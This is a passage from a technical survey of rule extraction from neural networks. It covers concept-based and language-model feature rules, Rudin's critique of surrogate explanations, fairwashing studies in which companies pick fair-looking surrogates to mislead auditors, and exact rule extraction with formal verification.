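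In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) tried to solve the rarity problem by grouping features. Their program factorises the data matrix to find words, films or web pages that tend to occur together, and assigns each one to a single group. A condition then refers to the share of a person's activity that falls into a group, such as films of a certain type. They fitted trees with at most 32 leaves to a classifier's answers, once with single features and once with groups. On two datasets they also tried handmade categories. The constant-answer column is calculated from the share of positive answers.

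| Task | Constant "no" | Single features | Automatic groups | Hand-made categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pictures on Flickr | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% | – |
| Gender from Facebook likes | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% | 77.7% |
| Gender from films watched | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 71.5% |
| Newsgroup posts about atheism | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% | – |

Across the nine datasets, automatic groups raised fidelity by an average of 6 points. The Flickr result is the most striking, because rules on single features did no better there than an empty list. Grouping didn't help with the newsgroup posts, where all the scores are close to that of the constant answer. The hand-made categories are the easiest to understand, but they gave lower fidelity than the automatic groups on both datasets where they were tested, and for films they were no better than always answering "no". Someone has to work out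 what the members of an automatic group have in common, and Ramon and colleagues assumed that people could do this but didn't test it. The classifiers in this table are logistic regressions, so the gain for a deep network could be different.

### Images and concepts

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Burkhardt and colleagues extract rules for the filters, so the length of a rule depends on the filter's size, not the image's. A rule for a five-by-five-pixel filter involves at most 25 pixels, and a reader could draw it as a small pattern.

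Filters in later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Several programs convert each filter into a yes-or-no condition, "active for this image" or "not active", and learn rules from the conditions. Someone then has to name the filters. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (2025) helps with this by drawing a box around the part of the image that makes a condition true, which people can refine. Its program is designed for vision transformers as well as convolutional networks.

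Other researchers choose the concept names first. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes a concept-based model as having at least an encoder, which turns pixels into concepts such as "red" and "round", and a predictor, which uses the concepts to predict a class. Logic explained networks are predictors that also give a logical formula for each class. The formulas explain the network's own predictions, so the network is a surrogate only when someone trains it to imitate another network.

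Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) explain existing image classifiers with formulas over concepts that people recognise. An invented example is "(wheels and windscreen) or (handlebars and pedals)". The formulas are monotone, so they can require a concept to be present but never absent. If an image satisfies the formula, the classifier is guaranteed to give the class a high score. For several classes at once, Vasu and colleagues produce an "explanation list" over the same concepts, which is about as close as this literature comes to a rule list for images.

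No one appears to have published a Bayesian rule list fitted to concepts or to hidden activations. Buhrmester and colleagues describe the method as one for tabular data, and researchers have used it on such data. Nothing technical prevents the extension, because the method accepts any table of yes-or-no conditions and a concept encoder produces such a table. It is harder to establish whether the rules would still describe the original network.

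### How much fidelity two steps can lose

Suppose a concept-based model agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, and a rule list agrees with the concept-based model on 93%. The list can differ from the network only on inputs where at least one of these two steps introduces a disagreement. These make up at most 5% + 7% = 12% of inputs, so the list must match the network on at least 88%. The limits have the same form as those that relate accuracy to fidelity. If the two steps have fidelities $p$ and $q$, the fidelity of the rules to the network lies between $p+q-1$ and $1-|p-q|$. The upper limit here is 98%, which the list would reach if it corrected every input on which the concept-based model disagrees with the network. If there are two classes and the errors of the two steps are independent, the expected fidelity is 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 88.7%, close to the lower limit. A third step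 with 95% fidelity would reduce the guaranteed minimum to 83%.

One can easily avoid relying on this guarantee by fitting the rules to the network's own answers, with the concepts as inputs, and measuring fidelity against the network directly. Reporting only the 93% would be misleading, because it measures how well the rules match the intermediate model.

Direct fitting can't recover information that the concepts leave out. Suppose 100 images all have wheels and a windscreen and no other listed concept, and the network classifies 70 as cars and 30 as buses. Any rule over these concepts has to give all 100 images the same answer, so it can match the network on at most 70. CORELS uses the same kind of unavoidable error in its bounds. Adding the concept "long" might separate the cars from the buses, but a network may also rely on something that has no name.

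Errors in recognising the concepts also matter. If a rule has four conditions and the encoder gets each concept right for 95% of images, all four are guaranteed to be right together for only 80% of them. A reader who checks the rule against the image could therefore disagree with it in up to one case in five, even if the rule's fidelity is high.

### Attention features in GPT-2

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the activations $x_i$ at the tokens so far, a head outputs

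$$y_t = \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,W_V x_i,$$

where $W_V$ is a matrix of weights. The attention weights $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1 and grow exponentially with a score for each pair of tokens.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the many patterns that share a model's units. It rewrites each row of activations as a sum of learned directions,

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

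with nearly all the amounts $f_j(x)$ equal to zero. Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and many features turn out to have a recognisable meaning, such as Canadian cities. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how well the method works.

Sparse autoencoders can also supply conditions for ordinary tables. *XNNTab* (2025) attaches a rule to each feature of a network for tabular data, with about 2.4 conditions per rule. But on one dataset, an average of 19 of the 57 features were active per decision, so a reader would have to combine about 19 short rules to understand a typical decision.

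People usually name a language model's features by reading the texts that activate them most, which is slow and subjective. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the model's weights instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and described three types of rule.

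Under a skip-gram rule, a feature activates when one token follows another at any distance. One feature in the first layer has the rule "If … then". When the current token is "then", the attention head gives extra attention to an earlier "If" (a score of 0.132), and "If" contributes positively to the feature (a score of 0.139). The pattern appears in all the texts that activate this feature most strongly.

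In an absence rule, a token prevents the feature from becoming active. Another first-layer feature follows the rule "://" … "com", so it usually marks the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" appears in the text. The token "://" contributes 0.119 to the feature and "twitter" contributes −0.007. To see why such a small negative number can matter, suppose there are ten tokens, with attention scores of 2 for "://" and 0 for the other nine. The share of attention on "://" is $e^2/(e^2+9) = 45\%$, which contributes 0.054. If "twitter", with a score of 3, replaces one of the nine, the share for "://" falls to 21% and "twitter" takes 57%, so the total is 0.021. Almost all of the drop comes from "twitter" diverting attention from "://".

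A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs. For example, one feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. An attention head can count occurrences if the first token of the text has a fixed weight before the weights are divided by their total. If that weight is 9 and each "games" has a weight of 1, one occurrence receives 10% of the attention, two together receive 18% and three receive 25%. A feature with a threshold of 20% then becomes active only at the third occurrence.

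Finding these rules requires a shortcut, because the 24,576 input features form about 600 million pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 input features that contribute most to it and, for each of those, the 100 token features that attend to it most strongly. They then rank these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small set of examples.

The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 features from each attention head by using them to predict whether a feature is active at a given token. About 100 rules were enough to describe most of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and still scored worse, perhaps partly because their input features are themselves hard to describe, whereas each input in the first layer corresponds directly to a token.

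The test is fairly lenient. Its positive examples are the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and its negative examples are random texts. A random text seldom contains "://" followed by "com" with "twitter" nearby, so a skip-gram rule is penalized little for ignoring the exception. Absence rules seem to be common, however. Friedman and colleagues found a competing token for most skip-gram features, and between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained one. Inserting competing tokens into texts made the features less active.

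The number of rules is also discouraging. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoder for each head has 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, describing every feature would take about 29 million rules, and the description would still omit the layers between the attention heads. The rules explain when one internal feature is active, which is a much smaller task than explaining the model's answers.

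### Rules for larger language models in 2026

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich apply rules to single neurons in language models with up to seven billion parameters. They note that Bayesian rule lists and similar methods assume explicit features. Their program, MechaRule, gets its features from another language model, which compares correct and incorrect answers and suggests conditions. For arithmetic, these include "the first number is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200".

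MechaRule then looks for neurons that can change whether an answer is correct. It replaces the activations of a group of neurons with their average values, and it skips the group if this has little effect. Otherwise it divides the group and tests the parts. If one neuron out of 1,024 mattered, ten rounds of halving would find it. The search found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the computation needed to test every neuron individually. The program then learns a rule for each neuron it finds, which predicts which answers change when that neuron is switched off.

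Switching off all the neurons the method found turned at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers into wrong ones. The rules for when those neurons matter were less successful. Across six combinations of model and task, Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential neurons, but only 399 of them, or 23%, had a rule whose predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.7 or more on test cases.

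Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, return to the original task of reproducing a classifier's answers. They fine-tuned language models to classify short texts and looked for a few internal conditions that predict the result. Their method works as follows:

1. Translate the hidden activations at each token into the words in the model's vocabulary that they point to most strongly.
2. For each text, record which words appear anywhere in these translations.
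3. Keep the words whose frequency differs most between the classifier's two answers.
4. Fit either a formula with at most five conditions or a weighted sum of 16 conditions.

They compared the results with a weighted sum of 16 words that occur in the text. All figures measure fidelity on test data for a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

| Task | Most common answer | 16 words in the text | Formula, up to 5 internal conditions | Sum of 16 internal conditions |
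|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

A single internal condition gave an average fidelity of 76.7%, and 16 conditions gave 88.8%. These results are impressive for such short explanations, except on sarcasm. One condition reached only about 58% on that task, compared with 54.8% for always giving the same answer, and 16 conditions removed less than half of the constant answer's mismatches. This may be because sarcasm depends on how the parts of a sentence relate to each other.

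The names of the conditions can mislead readers about what a rule means, because the named word occurs in the text only about 10% of the time. For example, the condition "amazing" is true for "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" because of the activations at "soooo". In a comparison on four tasks, conditions from a sparse autoencoder gave slightly higher fidelity (91.7% against 89.9%), but they have no names.

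The classifier's mistakes give a stricter test. On 281 texts that it got wrong, the weighted sums gave the same wrong answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for words in the text. When Gao and colleagues kept the 16 conditions but fitted the weights to the true labels, the new sums still repeated 63.7% of the mistakes. Almost everything the rules capture about this particular classifier therefore comes from the conditions, which were read from its activations, rather than from fitting the weights to its answers.

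Another limitation of the rules is that evaluating their conditions requires running the classifier. Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network to predict the 16 conditions from the text, so that the rules could work without the classifier. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the small network got all 16 conditions right for only 18.4% of texts. When they also trained it on the classifier's answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the conditions became less accurate. The small network's errors tended to push the sum towards the classifier's answer, so the rules matched the classifier's answers more often but described its internal state less well.

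## The case against surrogate explanations, 2019 onwards

Cynthia Rudin helped to develop Bayesian rule lists, SBRL, CORELS and falling rule lists, all of which people can read directly. She objects to fitting such models to a neural network's predictions and calling the result an explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019, that people who make decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should replace the network with a readable model.

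### Rudin's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A surrogate that gave the network's answer for every input could replace the network, so nobody would need the network.
2. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for 10% of them, a person who receives an explanation can't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.
3. Even a surrogate that gives the right answers may use different features from the network.
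4. When the data have meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, a readable model usually predicts about as well as a network.
5. People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore use the readable model.

A perfect surrogate would make the network unnecessary, even if someone needed the network to find it, because the surrogate could then replace it. But the example of a surrogate that disagrees with the network on 10% of cases overstates the danger. Whoever runs the network on a case can check whether the surrogate gives the same answer, and can withhold the explanation if it doesn't. The claim that a surrogate may use different features from the network is the stronger part of the case, because comparing answers can't reveal when a surrogate reaches the network's answer for a different reason.

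Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS, the proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to the scores. The model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the score drops steeply with age among young people, a linear model fits that drop poorly, and race can make up part of the error because it correlates with age in the data. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all, beyond these correlations. Rudin proposes calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

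### A three-rule list against COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a readable replacement is the three-rule CORELS list for the Florida data, which used only three features and was about as accurate as COMPAS (66.5% versus 66.0%).

The rule list is also easier to use correctly. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per form, while the list needs three. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms for the list. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

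However, COMPAS is a formula that experts designed by hand, not a neural network, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The example therefore shows that a short list can replace a secret formula, but not that it can replace a network. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on that point. It reports results for a deep network trained on similar Florida records for another purpose. The network was right for 67% of people in the test data, which made it only slightly more accurate than three rules.

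A readable model isn't necessarily fair. Angelino and colleagues found similar racial gaps in the error rates of COMPAS and their own rule lists, though with a rule list everyone can see which rules produce the gap.

### How often a readable model is accurate enough

Rudin bases the claim about accuracy partly on experience. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model that added up separate contributions from the features. The model predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

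There is also a theoretical argument that accurate, readable models are plausible in many fields. The larger the Rashomon set, which is the set of almost equally accurate models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. This doesn't guarantee such a model for any particular dataset.

Other evidence suggests that short models often lose a little accuracy. The single Bayesian rule list for strokes, for example, ranked patients slightly less well than random forests. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate than decision trees and decision lists. *XNNTab* beat simpler readable models on every dataset but one, where it tied with logistic regression.

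Researchers have had more success with models that are readable in a looser sense. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a large pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the labels of known cases. Its average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of that of a leading opaque model. A reader can see which known cases counted and by how much, but a network still computes how similar the cases are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Models that add up a curve for each feature and methods that search for a formula were the best at predicting quantities. Methods that require very small models took much longer to train.

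Some fairly readable model therefore seems more likely than a short rule list to come close to a network's accuracy on tabular data. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems better because it would test, for each use, whether a readable model comes close in accuracy.

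### Replies to Rudin

Auditors and journalists reject the assumption that whoever wants an explanation can choose the model, because a company or a court has usually chosen it already. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) show how surrogates can help. They train one readable model to imitate a risk score and another to predict the true outcomes, then compare the two. If the imitation gives a feature much more weight than the outcome model does, the score may rely on that feature more than the outcomes justify.

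Tan and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a lender's scores and two sets of police data. They also developed a statistical test for missing features, which indicated that ProPublica's data probably lack something important that COMPAS uses. A surrogate fitted to those data cannot use the missing information, and race could act as a partial proxy for it. This supports Rudin's criticism of ProPublica, but also shows that careful work with surrogates can expose the surrogates' limits.

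Another reply is that no equally accurate readable model is available. No short list of rules about pixels or words classifies images or text as well as a large network. Rudin accepts this for rule lists but argues that readable models can take other forms. In one of Rudin's examples, a network identifies a bird by finding parts of the photo that resemble parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarity scores. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A reader can check which heads the network matched but not which features made them score as similar.

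Other defenders of surrogates deny that an explanation has to be right everywhere to be useful. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine. She concedes that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this. Some explanations are also correct without covering every case. Thrun's rules are proved to hold for the inputs they cover and don't apply to any others, so they are neither perfect surrogates nor wrong ones.

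Finding a fault is also easier than showing that there are none. If a surrogate suggests that a network uses the word "portable", someone can erase the word and see whether the network's answer changes. But the network may use the word even if it doesn't appear in the surrogate.

### Fair-looking lists for unfair models

In *Fairwashing*, Ulrich Aïvodji and five co-authors examined what happens when a company presents a surrogate as evidence that its model is fair. They imagined a group of people who complain about the decisions of a random forest, trained on separate data, and demand an explanation. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often they got the favourable answer. They then searched for rule lists that matched the model's answers for the complainants but had a smaller gap. From the lists with less than half the model's gap, they selected the one with the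 highest fidelity.

| Data | Groups compared | Model's gap | List's gap | List's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the income model and last for its surrogate rule list. For predicting reoffending, race ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for the list.

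The reoffending result is not very alarming, because an alert auditor would reject a surrogate with 75% fidelity. The income result is more worrying. A list that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, but it would probably match the income model on only 75–80% of people. The list in the table matches it on many more and still hides more than half of the gap.

The team also looked for explanations of single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, they found a list that gave the same answer and had no gap among similar people. This is a weak result because each list only had to match the model for one woman, so a list that rejected everyone would pass.

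The lists fitted the complainants slightly better than other people, which suggested that auditors might detect the deception by testing a list on a new group. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this in 2021 with four datasets, four kinds of black box (including deep networks) and four definitions of unfairness. They fitted rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates. The logistic regressions could be less than half as unfair as the black box and still have fidelity above 92% on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit defaults and 81% on reoffending.

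The results for incomes and reoffending are stronger evidence than those for the bank data and credit default. A constant answer would also score well on the bank data, as in the RuleMatrix experiments. The credit default models had gaps of at most four points to begin with, so there was little to hide. On the reoffending data, the deep network's gap was 28 points.

Most surrogates did about as well on people outside the group of complainants as on those inside it, so the proposed test would miss most of the deceptions. The surrogates also carried over to other models. One had a fidelity of 95% to a deep network trained on incomes, and between 93% and 95% to three other black boxes. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

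### Why high fidelity leaves room for deception

Many different surrogates can match a network equally well, because their errors can fall on different cases. Suppose a network decides on loans for 500 men and 500 women, and a rule list gives the same answer for all but 20 men and 20 women. The network approves loans for those 20 men and refuses them to those 20 women, while the list does the opposite.

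| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 150 (30%) | 85 (17%) | 13 points |
| Rule list | 130 (26%) | 105 (21%) | 5 points |

The list has 96% fidelity overall and within each group. Another list with 96% fidelity could make its 40 mistakes in the opposite direction and show a gap of 21 points.

This example is as bad as it can get at that level of fidelity. If the list disagrees with the network on a share $\delta_1$ of one group and $\delta_2$ of the other, the approval rates can shift by at most these amounts, so

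$$|\text{gap of list} - \text{gap of network}| \le \delta_1 + \delta_2.$$

If a list has 99% fidelity in both groups, it can understate the gap between them by at most two percentage points. Overall fidelity limits this error much less when one group is small. If women were 10% of the applicants, a list with 96% overall fidelity could be wrong about 40% of the women.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to look for this kind of deception. One is to compare fidelity between groups, although the loan example would pass that test. The other, which Aïvodji and colleagues also propose, is to calculate the range of unfairness among all surrogates with similar fidelity. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is not evidence that the model is fair. The 2026 paper adds that no method can rule out such deception in general.

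An auditor who can query the network can simply calculate the gap from its answers, so a misleading list deceives only people who have to rely on it. But the calculated gap depends on which cases the auditor tests, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites work showing that a company can select a sample that looks both fair and representative. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing audits that withstand sophisticated manipulation is an unsolved problem.

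Rudin hopes to find a simple, accurate model among the variety of possible models, but the same variety allows a company to choose a convenient explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company can do this without attacking a particular explanation method, because the ordinary choices in producing an explanation leave enough freedom. This weakens the case for surrogates that a company supplies much more than the case for surrogates that an auditor builds independently.

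### What people conclude from an explanation

A surrogate can also hide which features a model uses, even when its fidelity is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that are always equal in the data. A model that uses only the second feature and an explanation that uses only the first will agree on every case. Auditors can detect the difference only by changing one feature without the other, as in tests of what a network relies on.

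Lakkaraju and Bastani then studied how such explanations affect trust. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail and recruited 47 law students. The students all agreed that a model should not use race or gender. The features they most wanted it to use were earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

The researchers deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some of the students. They also used an extended version of MUSE to generate three sets of rules that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

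| Students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons show that they judged mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. The instructions had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

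The surrogates left out race although the model used it. Rudin attributes the reverse mistake to ProPublica, whose surrogate used race although COMPAS may not have. Correlated features make both mistakes possible, and measuring fidelity can't detect either.

Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one organised by race and gender, and only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose the questions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, raises the broader concern that explanations lend authority to black boxes and discourage people from looking for a readable model.

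### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an approximate explanation can still help doctors. Doctors' own explanations often don't describe how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI highlighted the relevant parts of the image. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

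Hatherley and colleagues also report evidence against their own view. In some experiments, explanations made people accept an AI's answers less critically, or made people and AI perform worse together than they did without explanations. They recommend precautions such as having doctors make their own judgment first, or showing them several explanations. Showing several would also make it harder to hide a feature, unless the company selects them all. The radiology result is encouraging, but it concerns highlighted images, and rule lists may not help as much.

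*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) restates the critics' case, objecting that a tiny change in a case can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. This is a serious problem for methods such as LORE, which fit a new surrogate to each case. It matters less for a single list that describes the whole network, because everyone gets the same list and a different rule applies to a person only when one of their values crosses a cut-off. The paper also objects that surrogates of both kinds have no formal connection to how the network reached its decision, so someone who disproves the stated reason for a refusal may leave the real reason untouched.

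*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more moderate. It accepts that explanations of a finished network can succeed, but argues that nothing guarantees this, because ordinary training doesn't tie the network's predictions to anything a person can read. It advocates language models that are interpretable by design. If such models can match ordinary ones, the reply that no readable alternative exists for language will be much weaker, although the alternative won't be a short rule list.

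Both sides now accept that a surrogate can closely match a network's predictions and still misdescribe how the network reaches them. Hatherley and colleagues would still use such a surrogate if it helps people make better decisions. That seems reasonable for a doctor checking an AI's suggestion, who can also examine the patient. The surrogate is much less help to a defendant or a regulator, who needs to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

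## Exact rules and checking whether rules hold, 2022 onwards

Most objections to surrogates concern inputs for which the surrogate and the network give different outputs. A rule list that matched the network on every possible input would avoid these objections. It would also show which features affect the network's output, because it would have to match the network even on combinations of features that never occur in the data.

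Lal and Mithal's program NN2Rules produces such lists for small networks. It works from the weights, layer by layer, but unlike DeepRED and ECLAIRE, it doesn't approximate the hidden units with fitted trees. It requires categorical features, so users have to cut numeric features into ranges before training the network.

### From ReLU units to rules

Lal and Mithal explain the method with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five properties is an input that equals 1 if it applies and 0 if not. There are two hidden units:

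$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 3\,\text{red} + 2\,\text{yellow} + 2\,\text{small} + 3\,\text{medium} + 3\,\text{big} - 5)$$

The network answers "ripe" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is at least 0.

For a yellow tomato, the sum inside $h_1$ is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so $h_1$ is 0 whatever the size. For a red tomato, the sum is 0 if the tomato is small and 1 otherwise. It is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The conditions "yellow" and "red" therefore mark out two regions, and in each of them the unit is a simple linear function of the inputs. The second unit also gives 0 for every yellow tomato, and 0 or 1 for a red one depending on size. Adding the two units and subtracting 1 gives 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and −1 for all others. The network is therefore equivalent to this list:

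1. If red and medium, then ripe.
2. Else if red and big, then ripe.
3. Else not ripe.

In a deeper network, NN2Rules repeats this for each layer. It intersects the regions of all the units that feed into a new unit. Within each intersection, the new unit's sum is again a linear function of the original inputs, and the program splits the intersection wherever that sum changes sign.

Ten units with ten regions each could have up to ten billion intersections. NN2Rules avoids this growth by fixing the order of the features. Every rule must give a value for the first feature before it can mention the second, and so on. Two rules can then apply to the same case only if one starts with all the conditions of the other, so combining two lists of $n$ rules produces at most $2n$ rules.

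The fixed order also makes the lists longer than necessary. If a network classified every big tomato as ripe, the rule "if big, then ripe" would be enough, but because colour comes first, the program has to write one rule for red and big and another for yellow and big. Lal and Mithal call this fragmentation and leave it for future work.

### The price of complete fidelity

Lal and Mithal tested the program on networks with two hidden layers of only six and three units. The table counts the rules for the positive class, because everything else is negative by default. "Distinct positive cases" is the number of rules needed to memorise the positive training cases one by one. The shorter list keeps only rules that apply to at least one training case.

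| Dataset | Possible inputs | Distinct positive cases | Rules for 100% fidelity | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

On Adult, the exact list has 12,802 rules and is seven times as long as a list that memorises the positive training cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exact list gives the network's answer for all 108,864 possible inputs, while the memorised list doesn't cover new people. Both lists are too long for anyone to read. About 96% of the exact rules apply to no one in the training data, and removing them lowers fidelity by less than one point.

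Some of the length comes from fragmentation. In the worst case, a rule that depends only on the last of Adult's nine features would be split into 54,432 rules. It isn't clear how much shorter the list would be with a better order, so 12,802 is an upper limit on the number of rules an exact description needs. The network is much more compact. Its nine hidden units have at most $2^9 = 512$ combinations of on and off, and for each combination the output is a single weighted sum. Rules that fix one feature at a time are badly suited to the slanted boundary of a weighted sum, as Thrun had found with the robot arm.

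Complete fidelity is most valuable where the network is wrong. Lal and Mithal compared their lists with two trees, one fitted to the network's answers on the training inputs and the other to the true labels. The last three columns give fidelity on the test cases that the network misclassified. The full list scores 100% everywhere.

| Dataset | Fitted tree, all cases | Fitted tree, network's errors | Tree from true labels, network's errors | Shorter list, network's errors |
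|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94.9% | 85.5% | 83.4% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 53.8% |

On Cars, the fitted tree's fidelity falls from 95.1% overall to 38.5% on the network's errors. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 346 cars, on which the network made 13 mistakes and the tree 14, with only five in common. The tree trained without the network's answers repeated six of the network's 13 mistakes, one more than the fitted tree. These numbers are too small to prove much on their own, but they illustrate how a tree with 95% fidelity can still fail to reproduce most of a network's errors.

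The Nursery result suggests that pruning the exact lists is less safe than Lal and Mithal conclude. Removing 38 of the 280 rules barely affected overall fidelity, but the remaining rules reproduced only about half of the network's errors. The pruned rules covered inputs unlike the training data, on which a network is more likely to err.

They also argue that pedagogical methods are badly suited to explaining errors because these methods depend on the training data. The tree they tested does depend on it, but the network could quickly have labelled every possible input instead (1,728 for Cars and 108,864 for Adult), as in DeepRED's parity test. When there are too many inputs to label, the exact list could also be too long to write down.

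### A rule as a claim about every input

For larger networks, researchers have to extract rules by methods that can make mistakes and then check the results. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm defines a rule as a statement

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x)) \quad\text{for every input } x,$$

where $\varphi$ is a condition on the input and $\psi$ a condition on the output of the network $N$. A single exception makes the rule false.

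This is a much stricter standard than fidelity. If a rule list disagrees with the network on even one input, the rule that applies to that input is false. Checking each rule separately is still useful because some may hold without exception, and a reader could rely on those completely. When checking a rule, one has to add to $\varphi$ the condition that none of the antecedents above it holds.

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it leaves the output undetermined for some inputs. Both questions are hard to answer for unordered rules, but they don't arise for a rule list.

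### Why checking is hard

Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a certificate that a computer can verify in polynomial time. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in co-NP.

To show that checking is this hard, Wurm turns a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a rule. A 3-SAT formula is a series of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or", as in

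(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c).

The question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Wurm builds a network from the formula as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input $x$ between 0 and 1.
2. For each input, one part of the network computes $2x-1$, which stands for "true", and another computes $1-2x$, which stands for "false". A few ReLU units cut both off below 0 and above 1, so at most one of them is positive.
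3. For each clause, the network adds up the three matching values and cuts the sum off at 1.
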